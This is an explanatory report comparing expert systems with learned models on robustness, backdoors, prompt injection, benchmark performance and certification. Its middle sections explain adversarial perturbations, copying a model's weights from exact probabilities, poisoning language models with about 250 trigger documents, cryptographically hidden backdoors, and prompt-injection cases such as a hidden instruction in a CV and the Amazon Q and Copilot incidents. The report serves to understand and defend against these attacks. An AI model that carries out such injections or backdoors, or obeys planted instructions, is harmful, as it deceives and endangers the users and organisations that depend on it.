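The clinic's model has only two inputs, and the laboratory's measurement errors could move its score by at most 0.28 in either direction. A picture for VGG-16 has 150,528 colour values. If these run from 0 to 1, the average size of a weight is 0.01 and the attacker changes every value by one brightness step, or 1/255, the score moves by

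150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 5.9.

That is enough to raise the score from −2.95 to 2.95 and the probability from 5 to 95 percent, though nobody looking at the picture would notice the change.

Random noise of the same size barely changes the score, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.01, random changes of one brightness step typically move the score by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less than the attacker's changes do. A developer could therefore test the model on thousands of slightly noisy pictures and find no problem.

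Having many inputs helps an attacker only if the model spreads its weight over many of them. If one colour value had a large weight and all the others had zero weight, the others would be useless to an attacker.

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at Google proposed this explanation in 2014. Deep networks often behave almost linearly over short distances, so small changes to an input can add up in a similar way. In the paper's best-known example, an invisible change to an image of a panda made a network classify it as a gibbon with 99 percent confidence.

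This explanation leaves open why training produces weights that are so easy to exploit. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT argued that networks rely on patterns that people can't see but that do help to predict the label. They altered pictures imperceptibly so that a network would classify, say, a dog as a cat, and then labelled the altered picture "cat". They trained a new network only on such pictures, all of which looked mislabelled to people. The new network still classified most ordinary test photographs correctly, so the invisible changes must have contained information that helps to distinguish real cats from real dogs. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, adversarial examples arise partly because networks are trained to use any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people would use it.

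Attackers who have a model's weights can calculate how to change each input value to fool it. Müller and colleagues point out that companies usually let outsiders see only a model's answers, so attackers have to work out these changes from many queries, which take time and money. Finding the changes is easier if the model returns exact scores and not just a label. Attackers can also build their own network and look for changes that fool it, because the same altered picture often fools other networks.

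Vassilev and colleagues mention well-known cases in which altered images made driving software steer into the opposite lane, made a classifier mistake stop signs for speed limit signs, and led security systems to misidentify people wearing glasses. Researchers staged the best-known attacks to expose the weakness, so these cases don't show how often criminals use such attacks. A proof of local robustness can show that no alteration up to a stated size will change a system's classification of an image, but each proof covers only one image.

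A tiny change in the input can also change the result of the clinic's written rules. A patient with a platelet count of 100 gets the full dose, and one with a count of 99 gets a lower dose. But such a change matters only for patients near the threshold, and a doctor who sees the count knows the case is borderline. By contrast, a network can be confidently wrong about a picture that looks clear to a person. Readable parts don't always protect a system, however. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which an efficient search found small changes that fooled combinations of hundreds of decision trees.

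### Copying the model

An attacker may want a copy of a model to plan an evasion attack or to avoid paying for it. Stealing an expert system's model usually means copying a file or intercepting it in transit. Müller and colleagues note that a competitor could save the considerable cost of building a knowledge base, and that an intruder could study the copy before tampering with the original.

A learned model can leak through its answers even if nobody breaks in. If the clinic's fitted model reports its probabilities exactly, three patients are enough to reveal all its weights. Anyone can convert a probability p back into a score, because z = ln(p / (1 − p)). The three patients in the table near the start had scores of −0.8, 0.6 and −2.0, which give three equations:

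b + 2.8w₁ + 180w₂ = −0.8

b + 3.5w₁ + 110w₂ = 0.6

b + 2.0w₁ + 250w₂ = −2.0

The only solution is b = 12, w₁ = −2 and w₂ = −0.04, which are the clinic's weights. In 2016 Florian Tramèr and colleagues used this kind of calculation to copy models from commercial prediction services. A program that reports only "reduce" or "full dose" reveals much less with each answer, and rounding the probabilities also makes the model harder to copy.

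Large networks have too many weights for anyone to recover them all this way, but attackers may still get some. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the complete final layer of two small OpenAI language models for under $20 in queries, though the other layers remained secret. A competitor can also train another model on a model's answers, which often produces a useful substitute without revealing any of the original weights.

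### Poisoned training data

Someone who can alter training data can change a learned system without touching the finished model. In the clinic's one-number program, relabelling a single patient moved the white-cell threshold from 3.0 to 3.7. Müller and colleagues think companies would probably notice an attack that only made a model less accurate, blame the data and replace it.

A backdoor is harder to notice because it affects only inputs with a particular trigger. Berghoff and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises stop signs correctly but reads one with a yellow sticky note as a speed limit of 100. The network passes an ordinary test because none of the test pictures shows a stop sign with a yellow note.

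Language models seem especially exposed to poisoning because their developers collect so much text from the public web. In October 2025 a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to poison models of every size they tested (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of the collected text, such as 0.1 percent.

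They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Larger models received more text, as is usual. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The goal was for the models to write normally until they encountered the trigger and then produce gibberish. To test this, the researchers measured how much the perplexity of a model's text, or its unpredictability, rose after the trigger. An increase of more than 50 meant the text had noticeably deteriorated.

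With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 for every model size by the end of training. The attack failed with 100 documents. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them, even though the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of their training text. An attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same average length to reach the 0.1 percent that earlier researchers had assumed. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the larger amount of clean text.

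They found a similar pattern when they trained existing models further. In one experiment, they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

These experiments undermine the assumption that a bigger dataset automatically protects a model, but they don't show that someone could use 250 web pages to take control of a commercial chatbot. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and teaching a model something complicated might take many more documents. The models trained from scratch were also much smaller than today's largest ones and had not had the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot. In a separate experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, but the effect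 gradually weakened as training continued on clean text. An attacker would also have to get the documents into the training data and past any filters.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A company that pays someone else to train its model faces a more serious problem, because the trainer may hide a backdoor in it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a dishonest firm to build a model for approving loans. The firm could later sell applicants a "profile-cleaning" service, telling them which minor details to change so that the model approves them. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the bank can't detect the backdoor.

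The first method works with any model but hides the backdoor only from people who can't look inside the model. It uses a digital signature, a code that only someone with a secret key can produce but a program can easily check. The firm adds a check for a valid signature in minor details of the application, such as the last digits of the loan amount. If the check finds one, the model changes its answer. Otherwise, the model behaves exactly as before.

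The bank could test millions of applications without finding the backdoor. If the trigger were a secret ten-digit code, a random application would have a one in ten billion chance of matching it, and real signatures are much harder to match by chance. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one application on which the original and altered models disagree. Someone who has seen working triggers still can't make new ones. But an engineer who examines the model itself might notice the added check.

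The second method hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and training data. The dishonest firm uses the agreed training method and data but secretly chooses the numbers that should be random. No efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one. The proof covers only two fairly simple kinds of model: random Fourier features, in which training sets only the weights after a layer of random calculations, and networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units. Nobody has proved the same for the deep networks in current products.

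Both results concern a malicious trainer, who has much more control than someone who slips documents into the training data. They assume that no practical computer program can solve certain mathematical problems. Most cryptographers believe this, and much of modern encryption depends on similar assumptions, but nobody has proved it. A test that could run for an astronomically long time might find the backdoor.

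The theorem also limits verifiers. If someone found an undetectable backdoor for a training method that produced perfectly robust networks, no efficient test could distinguish a network with no adversarial examples from a backdoored one with an adversarial example for every input. An efficient verifier therefore could not certify the robust network without risking certifying the backdoored one.

The bank still has some options. It could require a proof that the firm followed the agreed training procedure, including an honest choice of random numbers, but this takes much more computing and doesn't help if the bank also depends on the firm to design the procedure. Training the model a little further might disrupt some backdoors, but Goldwasser and colleagues show how to make the signature kind survive this. Adding random noise to applications can make a backdoor useless if the bank knows the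 largest change the backdoor relies on, but a firm that knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that survives it.

A dishonest contractor could put a backdoor in an expert system too. If the backdoor were a rule approving every loan whose amount ends in 37, an auditor could read it. But it could also be hidden in the inference engine. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described how a compiler could add a backdoor to a program without leaving any trace in the source code. An engineer might still find such a backdoor by examining the machine code.

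Some backdoors are easier to reconstruct. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. The model has to learn the trigger from those examples, so anyone with the weights, the training method and a similar number of correctly labelled examples can learn it too. If the trigger depends on a secret that is too hard to learn from examples, the attack fails because the model can't learn it either. Experiments with four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights followed this pattern. However, the proof covers only the reconstruction of a trigger from labelled examples, which a defender may not have, and doesn't provide a way to detect a backdoor. It also doesn't contradict Goldwasser and colleagues, because their dishonest trainer can tamper directly with the model or its random numbers.

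### Instructions hidden in data

Language models have a further weakness because instructions and data reach them in the same form. For example, a recruiter might ask a model whether a CV meets a job's requirements, and the applicant might have hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it. If the model obeys, the applicant has carried out an indirect prompt injection. In a direct prompt injection, the person using the model writes the malicious instruction, often to get around the model's restrictions.

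Databases used to have a similar problem. Suppose the clinic's website pastes the name a patient enters into a command written in SQL, the usual language for databases. If an attacker enters text that is itself part of a command, the database may carry it out and reveal or delete other patients' records. Programmers can prevent this attack, called SQL injection, with a parameterised query, which fixes the command in advance and leaves a slot for the name. The database treats anything in that slot as a name, even if it looks like a command.

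The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that the comparison is misleading. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* explains that a language model has no equivalent of the slot. The developer's instructions and the applicant's CV become one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can add labels to mark where the CV begins and ends, but the model processes these as more text and may not treat them as boundaries.

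David C, a technical director at the centre, prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer permissions tricks into using its greater permissions on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C thinks developers may never be able to fix a language model completely, so they should limit the damage it can do, or not use one where they can't accept the remaining risk. Filters that block phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" don't solve the problem, because attackers can reword them in endless ways.

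The clinic's rule-based program avoids this problem as long as it accepts only numbers and fixed choices. A rule engine could have a similar flaw if its developers pasted users' text into the rules, but they could fix it the way database programmers do.

Prompt injection has already reached real products. In July 2025 someone got a malicious prompt into the VS Code extension for Amazon Q, a coding assistant, and Amazon distributed it in an official update. The prompt told the assistant to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon said that an error in the attacker's code kept the prompt from working and that no customer resources were affected. According to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*, experts see the incident as an example of AI amplifying existing security risks, not as a fundamentally new threat. The attacker first had to get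 into the extension's code, as in many older attacks on software suppliers.

In June 2025, the security company Aim Labs disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that was closer to the CV example. An outsider could email an employee a message with hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that message while answering a question from the employee, the instructions could make it send company data to the outsider. The employee didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

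SQL injection became less common only after many years of data breaches, when safer ways to write queries became standard. David C fears that companies are repeating this history by adding language models to products that weren't designed for the risk.

Some researchers are trying to build the missing distinction between instructions and data into language models. In 2025 Egor Zverev and colleagues proposed ASIDE, a model design that represents the same word differently depending on whether it belongs to the instructions or the data. In their tests, this made models better at keeping the two apart. The result weakens the argument that a language model can only have one undivided stream of tokens, but the model still has to learn to treat the two kinds differently, and nothing guarantees that it always will. Berghoff and colleagues observed in 2020 that published defences often failed once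 testers adapted their attacks to them, and Milad Nasr and colleagues confirmed this in 2025 with 12 newer defences for language models.

Developers have also made injections less likely to succeed by training models to ignore instructions in the material they read. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a success rate of about 1 percent in its own tests of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 using a web browser, and said this was still a meaningful risk. An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt had a 1 percent chance of success and the attempts were independent, 100 attempts would give a 63 percent chance of at least one success.

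## Which does better on the same task, and can the two be combined?

Researchers have rarely compared strong sets of written rules with strong fitted models on the same cases, but they have done so in medical diagnosis and driving.

### Diagnosing difficult patients

DXplain is an expert system that Massachusetts General Hospital has been developing since 1984. Its knowledge base covers more than 2,680 diseases and 6,100 clinical findings, with hundreds of thousands of data points relating them. A doctor enters a patient's findings, and DXplain returns a ranked list of diseases that could explain them. Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025) compared DXplain with two language models, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, in *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*. They tested the language models in March 2024.

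The researchers used 36 difficult cases, based on real patients, that three academic medical centres had prepared more than 20 years earlier. As far as they could tell, nobody had published the cases, so the language models were unlikely to have trained on them. They gave each language model the text of a case and asked for at least 25 diagnoses, starting with the most likely. DXplain accepts only terms from its own vocabulary, so six doctors marked the findings in the text, and Feldman and Hoffer, who did not know the diagnoses, then translated the findings into DXplain's terms.

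| Cases in which the system listed the correct diagnosis (of 36) | DXplain | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With laboratory results, anywhere in the top 25 | 26 (72%) | 23 (64%) | 21 (58%) |
| With laboratory results, in the top 5 | 14 (39%) | 13 (36%) | 8 (22%) |
| Without laboratory results, anywhere in the top 25 | 20 (56%) | 15 (42%) | 14 (39%) |
| Without laboratory results, in the top 5 | 10 (28%) | 7 (19%) | 10 (28%) |

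None of the differences was statistically significant. With only 36 cases, a score of 72 percent is compatible with a true rate of about 56 to 84 percent, and a score of 64 percent with a true rate of about 48 to 78 percent. The disagreements are more informative than the totals, because all the systems were given the same cases. Counting every version of the cases, DXplain listed seven diagnoses that GPT-4 missed, and GPT-4 listed four that DXplain missed. If a coin toss decided each of these 11 cases, DXplain would have a 27 percent chance of winning at least seven.

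The laboratory that ran the test also built DXplain. Its hospital group, Mass General Brigham, titled the press release *Traditional Diagnostic Decision Support Systems Outperform Generative AI for Diagnosing Disease*, a stronger claim than the numbers justify. The table also shows DXplain at its best, with every finding entered. Doctors who use it today enter only the findings they consider relevant. When the researchers did the same, with laboratory results included, DXplain listed 23 of the 36 diagnoses, as many as GPT-4.

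The wording of the request may have lowered GPT-4's score. In Feldman and colleagues' test, the correct diagnosis was among GPT-4's first five suggestions 36 percent of the time. They mention that another researcher, Rutledge, gave GPT-4 the same 36 cases and found the correct diagnosis among its first six suggestions 61 percent of the time. The extra suggestion is unlikely to account for that gap.

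DXplain's mistakes were easier to explain than GPT-4's. It missed a case of cryoglobulinaemia, a disorder of proteins in the blood, partly because its description of the disease lacked one laboratory finding. It also missed a torn aorta because its knowledge base counted three weeks of chest pain too strongly against that diagnosis. An editor can correct both entries, but nobody can find an equivalent entry to correct in GPT-4.

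Language models have improved greatly since then. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 of them, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models received each case in stages and answered questions about possible diagnoses, tests, the final diagnosis and treatment. Newer models generally did better than older ones. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90 percent of the time once it had all the information.

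The models did much worse at listing the possible diagnoses early in a case, where failure rates often exceeded 80 percent. That figure depends heavily on the scoring, which counted an answer as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one. A model that classifies each of eight options correctly 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, would get the whole question right only 17 percent of the time (0.8⁸).

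The study's main score is also easy to misread. Rao and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy in five areas on a five-pointed chart and measured the area inside the line. If a₁ to a₅ are the accuracies, the score is

(a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5.

A model that is 90 percent accurate in every area therefore scores 0.81. The scores in the study ranged from 0.64 to 0.78, while overall accuracy ranged from 81 to 90 percent.

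This study can't show how the models compare with DXplain, because it included no expert system. Its cases are on the public web, so the models may have been trained on them, and the researchers left optional reasoning settings off, which may have lowered some scores. Nobody seems to have published a test of DXplain against the newer models. Those models would probably do better than GPT-4 on the 36 cases, where GPT-4 was only three cases behind DXplain.

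### Driving in a simulator

nuPlan is a driving simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded traffic. A planner, the program that decides where the car goes next, drives for 15 seconds at a time and gets a score out of 100 for avoiding collisions, making progress, obeying speed limits and driving smoothly. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) compared rule-based and learned planners on it.

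The simplest rule-based planner in the comparison was more than 20 years old. It follows the middle of the lane and sets its acceleration with one formula:

acceleration = a × (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²).

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the car in front and s* the gap it should keep. Engineers choose a, the maximum acceleration, and δ, which controls how early the car eases off. With a = 1 and δ = 4, a car travelling at half its target speed with twice the required gap accelerates at 1 − 1/16 − 1/4, or about 0.69 metres per second squared. If the gap shrinks to s*, the acceleration drops just below zero and the car starts to slow down.

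This planner scored 76 when the other cars replayed their recorded movements and 77 when they reacted to it. The best learned planner scored 73 and 72 in the same two tests. Dauner's team then extended the formula into a planner called PDM-Closed, which scored 93 and 92. It generates 15 plans by combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane, simulates four seconds of each and picks the one with the best score. If even that plan would cause a collision within two seconds, it brakes hard.

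The learned planners had mostly been trained to predict what a human driver would do, and they were good at it. But each small steering error takes the car slightly further from the situations in the planner's training data, so the planner's next prediction is likely to be worse. One learned planner scored 86 for predicting the human driver's path and only about 50 for driving.

PDM-Closed had some advantages that a real car lacks. The simulator gave it a detailed map and the exact position of every other vehicle. It chose among plans with a formula much like the benchmark's own scoring, and it never changed lanes. In the reactive version of the test, the surrounding cars followed the same 20-year-old formula that PDM-Closed was built on. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced them with more realistic cars controlled by learned models, and the rule-based planners' scores fell.

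Learned planners have since caught up. The table gives scores on the same 1,118 scenarios. The scores come from *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) and *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026), which compiled them from several papers.

| Planner | Type | Recorded traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | rules | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| FlowDrive | learned | 91.2 | 85.4 |
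| CaRL | learned | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| GIGAFLOW | learned | not reported | 93.8 |
| FlowDrive* | learned, with rules added | 94.8 | 93.0 |
| Mosaic | rule-based and learned planners together | 95.6 | 94.2 |

GIGAFLOW beat PDM-Closed in reactive traffic without training on any nuPlan data. It learned by trial and error against copies of itself, which lets a planner practise recovering from its own mistakes. *CaRL* (2025) describes a planner that also learned by trial and error, from 500 million samples of simulated driving. Rule-based planners have continued to improve too. *RAD-LAD* (2026) describes a new one that replans more flexibly than PDM-Closed and, its developers claim, performs significantly better.

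All of these planners score near the top of the scale on ordinary traffic. On interPlan, a set of unusual scenarios, PDM-Closed and FlowDrive* both scored in the low 40s. Both scored zero when crashed cars blocked the road ahead.

In Look's experiment, the planners no longer get perfect information. UniAD is a learned driving system. Its neural network turns camera images into a list of vehicles, forecasts of their movements and a map of the road, and a learned planner then chooses the path. Look kept the network's output and replaced only the planner, trying 16 combinations of textbook methods in a photorealistic simulator. Nine beat UniAD's planner, and the best raised the average score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of those, the best textbook planner completed the route using the same information, so the learned planner caused those crashes.

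These results come from a single learned system, and a newer one scored 44.9 on the same scenarios. The simulator also doesn't penalise driving in the oncoming lane, which probably helped any planner that swerves around obstacles.

Look did not try to replace the part of UniAD that recognises vehicles, and nobody has a set of written rules that could compete with it. The same is true of transcribing speech, translating and answering open-ended questions. For these tasks, an organisation can only choose which learned system to use and what to put around it.

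### Rules that can overrule a model

One way to combine the two is to have a simple program check each action a model proposes before it is carried out. Aircraft engineers call this runtime assurance. A complicated controller flies the aircraft while a monitor predicts where it is heading. If the aircraft approaches a limit, the monitor switches control to a simpler backup that engineers have thoroughly verified. They have to prove that the monitor switches in time and that the backup works from there, but they don't have to prove anything about the complicated controller.

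The US Air Force has used such a system on F-16 fighters since 2014, with a human pilot in the role of the unverified controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System repeatedly calculates a climbing escape path and compares it with a map of the terrain. At the last moment when escape is still possible, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. It has saved at least ten pilots, several of whom had lost consciousness.

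Mosaic applies the same idea to cars and measures the benefit. PDM-Closed and FlowDrive* each propose a plan. A checker rejects any plan that would cause a collision within two seconds, assuming that other road users keep their current speed and direction. A scoring formula then picks the best remaining plan. If the checker rejects both plans, the car brakes in a straight line.

The combined planner caused 40 collisions in the 1,118 scenarios without the checker and 16 with it. The two original planners, which have weaker checks of their own, caused 25 each. Adding the second planner didn't reduce collisions, since FlowDrive* alone with the new checker caused 15. But it improved the overall score, because one planner often had a good plan when the other didn't.

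Mosaic needed 2.0 seconds of computing per scenario, compared with 1.7 for FlowDrive* and 1.4 for PDM-Closed. It used emergency braking at only 0.12 percent of time steps. Of the 16 remaining collisions, Le Large and colleagues attribute ten to scenarios in which no planner could have avoided a collision and two to errors in assigning blame. The other four came from noisy data or from road users who changed speed or direction when the checker assumed they would not.

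A checker of this kind also needs a safe action to fall back on. A car can brake to a stop, but a plane at cruising height or a surgical robot halfway through a cut has no equivalent. Mosaic's designers roughly doubled the car's emergency deceleration, from 4.05 to 8 metres per second squared. Stopping distance is v²/(2 × deceleration), where v is the car's speed, so at 15 metres per second the change shortens it from about 28 metres to 14.

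### Rules around a language model

In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed CaMeL, which limits the damage that an indirect prompt injection can do.

Suppose a receptionist at the clinic tells an assistant, "Email Mrs Lee's blood counts to the doctor named in her referral letter." An attacker has hidden a sentence in the letter telling the assistant to send every patient's records to an outside address. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

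1. A first language model reads the receptionist's request, but not the letter, and writes a short program: find the letter, extract the doctor's address, fetch Mrs Lee's counts, send one email.
2. A second language model reads the letter and extracts the address. It has no access to email or any other tool.
3. An ordinary program runs these steps and records where each value came from.
4. Before the email goes out, fixed rules check it. One might allow patient data to go only to addresses in the hospital's directory.

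The hidden sentence can't add a step, because the model that wrote the program never received it. It could still cause the second model to extract the attacker's address, but the program records that this address came from the letter, and the rule blocks the email. CaMeL thus separates commands from data outside the model, as a parameterised query does for a database.

CaMeL completed 77 percent of the simulated office tasks in AgentDojo with its guarantees in force, while the same kind of assistant without protection completed 84 percent. CaMeL also processed nearly three times as much text. Someone has to write its rules, and if they require the user's approval too often, the user may start approving everything. The guarantees also don't cover the content of an answer, so if the receptionist asks for a summary of the letter, the attacker can still make the summary false.

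CaMeL belongs to a family of designs that Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues described in June 2025. Their general principle is that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with serious consequences. In the strictest design, the model only translates a request into one item from a fixed menu, such as "show my next appointment", and never sees the result. Text hidden in the result therefore cannot reach the model, but the assistant can do little more than match requests in ordinary language to menu items. More flexible designs make assistants more useful but give attackers more opportunities.

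### Models that prepare the input for rules

A language model can also turn free text into terms an expert system accepts, a job that six doctors did for DXplain. People are not very consistent at this job. In a sample of the DXplain cases, three doctors read each case. Of the findings that at least one of them thought relevant, all three agreed on only 20 percent, and half were chosen by only one doctor.

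In *Expertise Is What We Want*, Al-Dajani, Duchicela and colleagues (2025) call this combination a Large Language Expert. Color Health, an American company, built one to work out which tests a patient with newly diagnosed cancer still needs before treatment. A language model translates published guidelines into logical rules, which experts review. The rules depend on questions such as "Is the patient younger than 65?" For each patient, a language model answers these questions from the medical records with yes, no or unknown, and cites the sentences it used. A doctor corrects any wrong answers. An ordinary program then applies the rules, and the doctor checks the recommended tests.

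The company tried the system on the records of 100 patients from the University of California, San Francisco. The system processed each patient's records twice, first as they stood at diagnosis and then as they stood just before treatment. The doctor changed 2.1 percent of the 12,532 answers and 4.5 percent of the 2,971 recommendations. After removing the doctor's mistakes and problems specific to the study, Al-Dajani's team counted 1.3 percent of the answers as real errors.

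That rate amounts to about 163 wrong answers across 200 sets of records, or nearly one per set. If a rule depends on five answers, each with an independent 1.3 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.987⁵, or 6.3 percent. Over a third of the real errors involved dates. For one patient who was 56 at diagnosis, the model answered that she was not younger than 65. A rule that offers genetic testing to patients under 65, even if applied correctly, would then not have offered it to her.

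Reviewing a case took the doctor a median of about 4 minutes for colon cancer and 7 for breast cancer. The company compares these times with the hours doctors say they spend on such reviews, but it didn't time anyone working without the system. It also didn't test the language model or the rules alone, so the study can't show how much the combination adds. The only judge was a doctor employed by the company, who saw the system's answers before forming an opinion and may have missed some errors.

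Easier maintenance is the benefit that can be shown without a trial, since experts can edit a single rule when a guideline changes. Al-Dajani and colleagues also let a hospital give its own rules priority over the national ones, but they warn that a local rule could accidentally override part of a national rule that the hospital wanted to keep.

### Logic engines that check an answer

A language model can also answer first, with a logic engine checking the result. Suppose a chatbot drafts this reply to a nurse: "Her platelets are 90, so give the full dose." A language model translates the reply into two statements, platelets = 90 and dose = full. The logic engine compares them with the clinic's rule that a count below 100 means a reduced dose, finds a contradiction and blocks the answer.

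The engine makes practically no mistakes, so the weak point is the translation. Sam Bayless and colleagues at Amazon, which sells such a service, have a model translate each answer several times and accept the result only if the translations agree. In 2025 they reported a soundness of over 99 percent, which means the system almost never approved an answer that did not follow from the rules. The customer pays for the extra translations and has to decide what to do with answers the system can't confirm.

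In Logic-LM, which Liangming Pan and colleagues published in 2023, the language model only translates a puzzle into logic, and a logic engine does the reasoning. If the translation causes an error, the model gets the error message and tries again. On average, this improved accuracy by 18 percent over having the model reason step by step in words. The puzzles had precise answers and few hidden assumptions, which is seldom true of a medical letter.

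Mathematics suits this method best, because a model can write its whole answer in a formal language and a small program can check every line. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, two Google DeepMind systems used formal methods to solve four of the six problems. People first translated the problems into formal language by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while the human contestants had nine hours. The checker guarantees that a proof is valid, but not that the person translated the problem correctly.

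### How much risk remains

How much a set of rules reduces risk depends on two separate numbers. Coverage, c, is the share of the model's errors that the rules address at all. Detection, d, is the share of those that the rules actually catch. If the model errs in a proportion e of cases, the proportion of cases with an uncaught error is

e × (1 − c × d).

Suppose the model errs in 1 percent of cases, and the rules cover 80 percent of those errors and catch 99 percent of the ones they cover. In 100,000 cases, the model makes 1,000 errors. The rules cover 800 of them and catch 792, which leaves 8 covered errors and 200 uncovered ones. The combined system's error rate is therefore about 0.21 percent, and 96 percent of the remaining errors are ones the rules don't cover.

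| Situation | Errors left in 100,000 cases |
|---|---|
| No rules | 1,000 |
| Rules cover 80% and catch 99% of those | 208 |
| Detection improves to 100% | 200 |
| Coverage improves to 90% instead | 109 |
| Half the covered errors come from a wrong input that also misleads the rules | 604 |

Making the existing rules perfect would remove only 8 more errors, whereas covering half of the fifth they don't yet cover would remove 99. Extending coverage is harder, because developers have to think of a kind of mistake before they can write a rule against it, and the same difficulty made expert systems brittle.

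The calculation leaves out false alarms. If the rules also block 1 percent of the 99,000 correct answers, they stop 990 good answers along with 792 bad ones. More than half of the alarms would then be false, and the people handling them might start ignoring them.

It also assumes that errors occur at random. An attacker who learns which errors the rules cover can aim for the others, and then the 80 percent coverage offers little protection.

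### Whether combined systems are safer

Müller and colleagues distinguish between sequential and entangled combinations. In a sequential design, one part passes its output to the other, as in Color Health's system. In an entangled design, the learned and symbolic parts are interwoven and can't be examined separately. Müller and colleagues expect an attack on a combined system to require more knowledge, since the attacker may have to understand both parts and how they interact. But they point out that the symbolic part inherits the learned part's errors, so an attacker who can cause errors in the learned part may not need to attack the rules.

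Their argument rests on reasoning, but Look's driving results support the second half of it. The best textbook planner gained most where UniAD's network described the scene well, for example when a car was standing in the road. When another car steered straight at the self-driving car, the network did not predict the turn, so the planner's collision check worked correctly but used a wrong forecast. The textbook planner scored 12.9 in that situation, slightly below the 13.9 of the learned planner it had replaced.

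Rules can also be used during training, which is close to the entangled case. Some learned planners had copied human drivers' habit of speeding. *Plan-R1* (2025) trained a planner further by rewarding it for following written driving rules, and it became more reliable. But after training, the rules exist only as changes to the weights, and nothing stops the car from breaking one.

Whether a rule adds safety therefore depends a good deal on where its facts come from. CaMeL's rule about email addresses works even when a model has been deceived, because an ordinary program keeps track of where each address came from. The clinic could add a rule that nobody with a white-cell count below 0.5 gets the full dose. If a language model misreads the count in a letter, the rule will catch the error if it reads the count directly from the laboratory's database, but will repeat the error if it uses the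 count the model extracted.

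## How are regulators and standards bodies changing what they ask for?

Civil aviation has some of the strictest rules for approving software. Its main standard is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA wrote with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. Nobody can test software for the billions of hours needed to show that it almost never fails, so DO-178C doesn't set a maximum failure rate. It specifies how engineers must develop and check the software, and requires more checks where a failure would do more harm. Level A covers software whose failure could bring down an aircraft. Levels B, C and D cover software whose failure would have hazardous, major and minor effects, respectively.

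### Tracing code to requirements

Engineers first write down what the software must do, then break each requirement into smaller ones until a programmer can turn them into code. They link every requirement to its code and its tests. After running the tests, they look for code that no test has run. They may find that a test or a requirement is missing. If the code has no purpose, they must remove it. They can keep code that is deliberately switched off if they show that it can't run by accident.

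Suppose someone had slipped a line into the clinic's rule-based program that gave the full dose to any patient whose record number ends in 37, and the program then went through this process. No requirement mentions record numbers, so the tests would probably never trigger that line, and the engineers would find it among the code that hadn't run. Even if a test patient's number ended in 37, the engineers could not link the line to a requirement.

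At level A, tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. For the rule "if white cells are below 3 or platelets are below 100, reduce the dose", three test patients are enough: one with both counts normal, one with only white cells low and one with only platelets low. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, so twenty conditions need at least 21, while a complete table would have 1,048,576 rows. These tests can't prove that every combination gives the right result.

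Tracing also can't show that a requirement is right. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, flight-control software was doing what Boeing had specified when it repeatedly pushed the nose down because of readings from a single faulty sensor.

### What has no counterpart in a network

Aircraft engineers can still apply the software standard DO-178C to the code that multiplies a network's weights, but some of its steps don't work for the weights themselves. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, list those steps. They point out that much of the intended behaviour comes from training data instead of written requirements, and that nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights.

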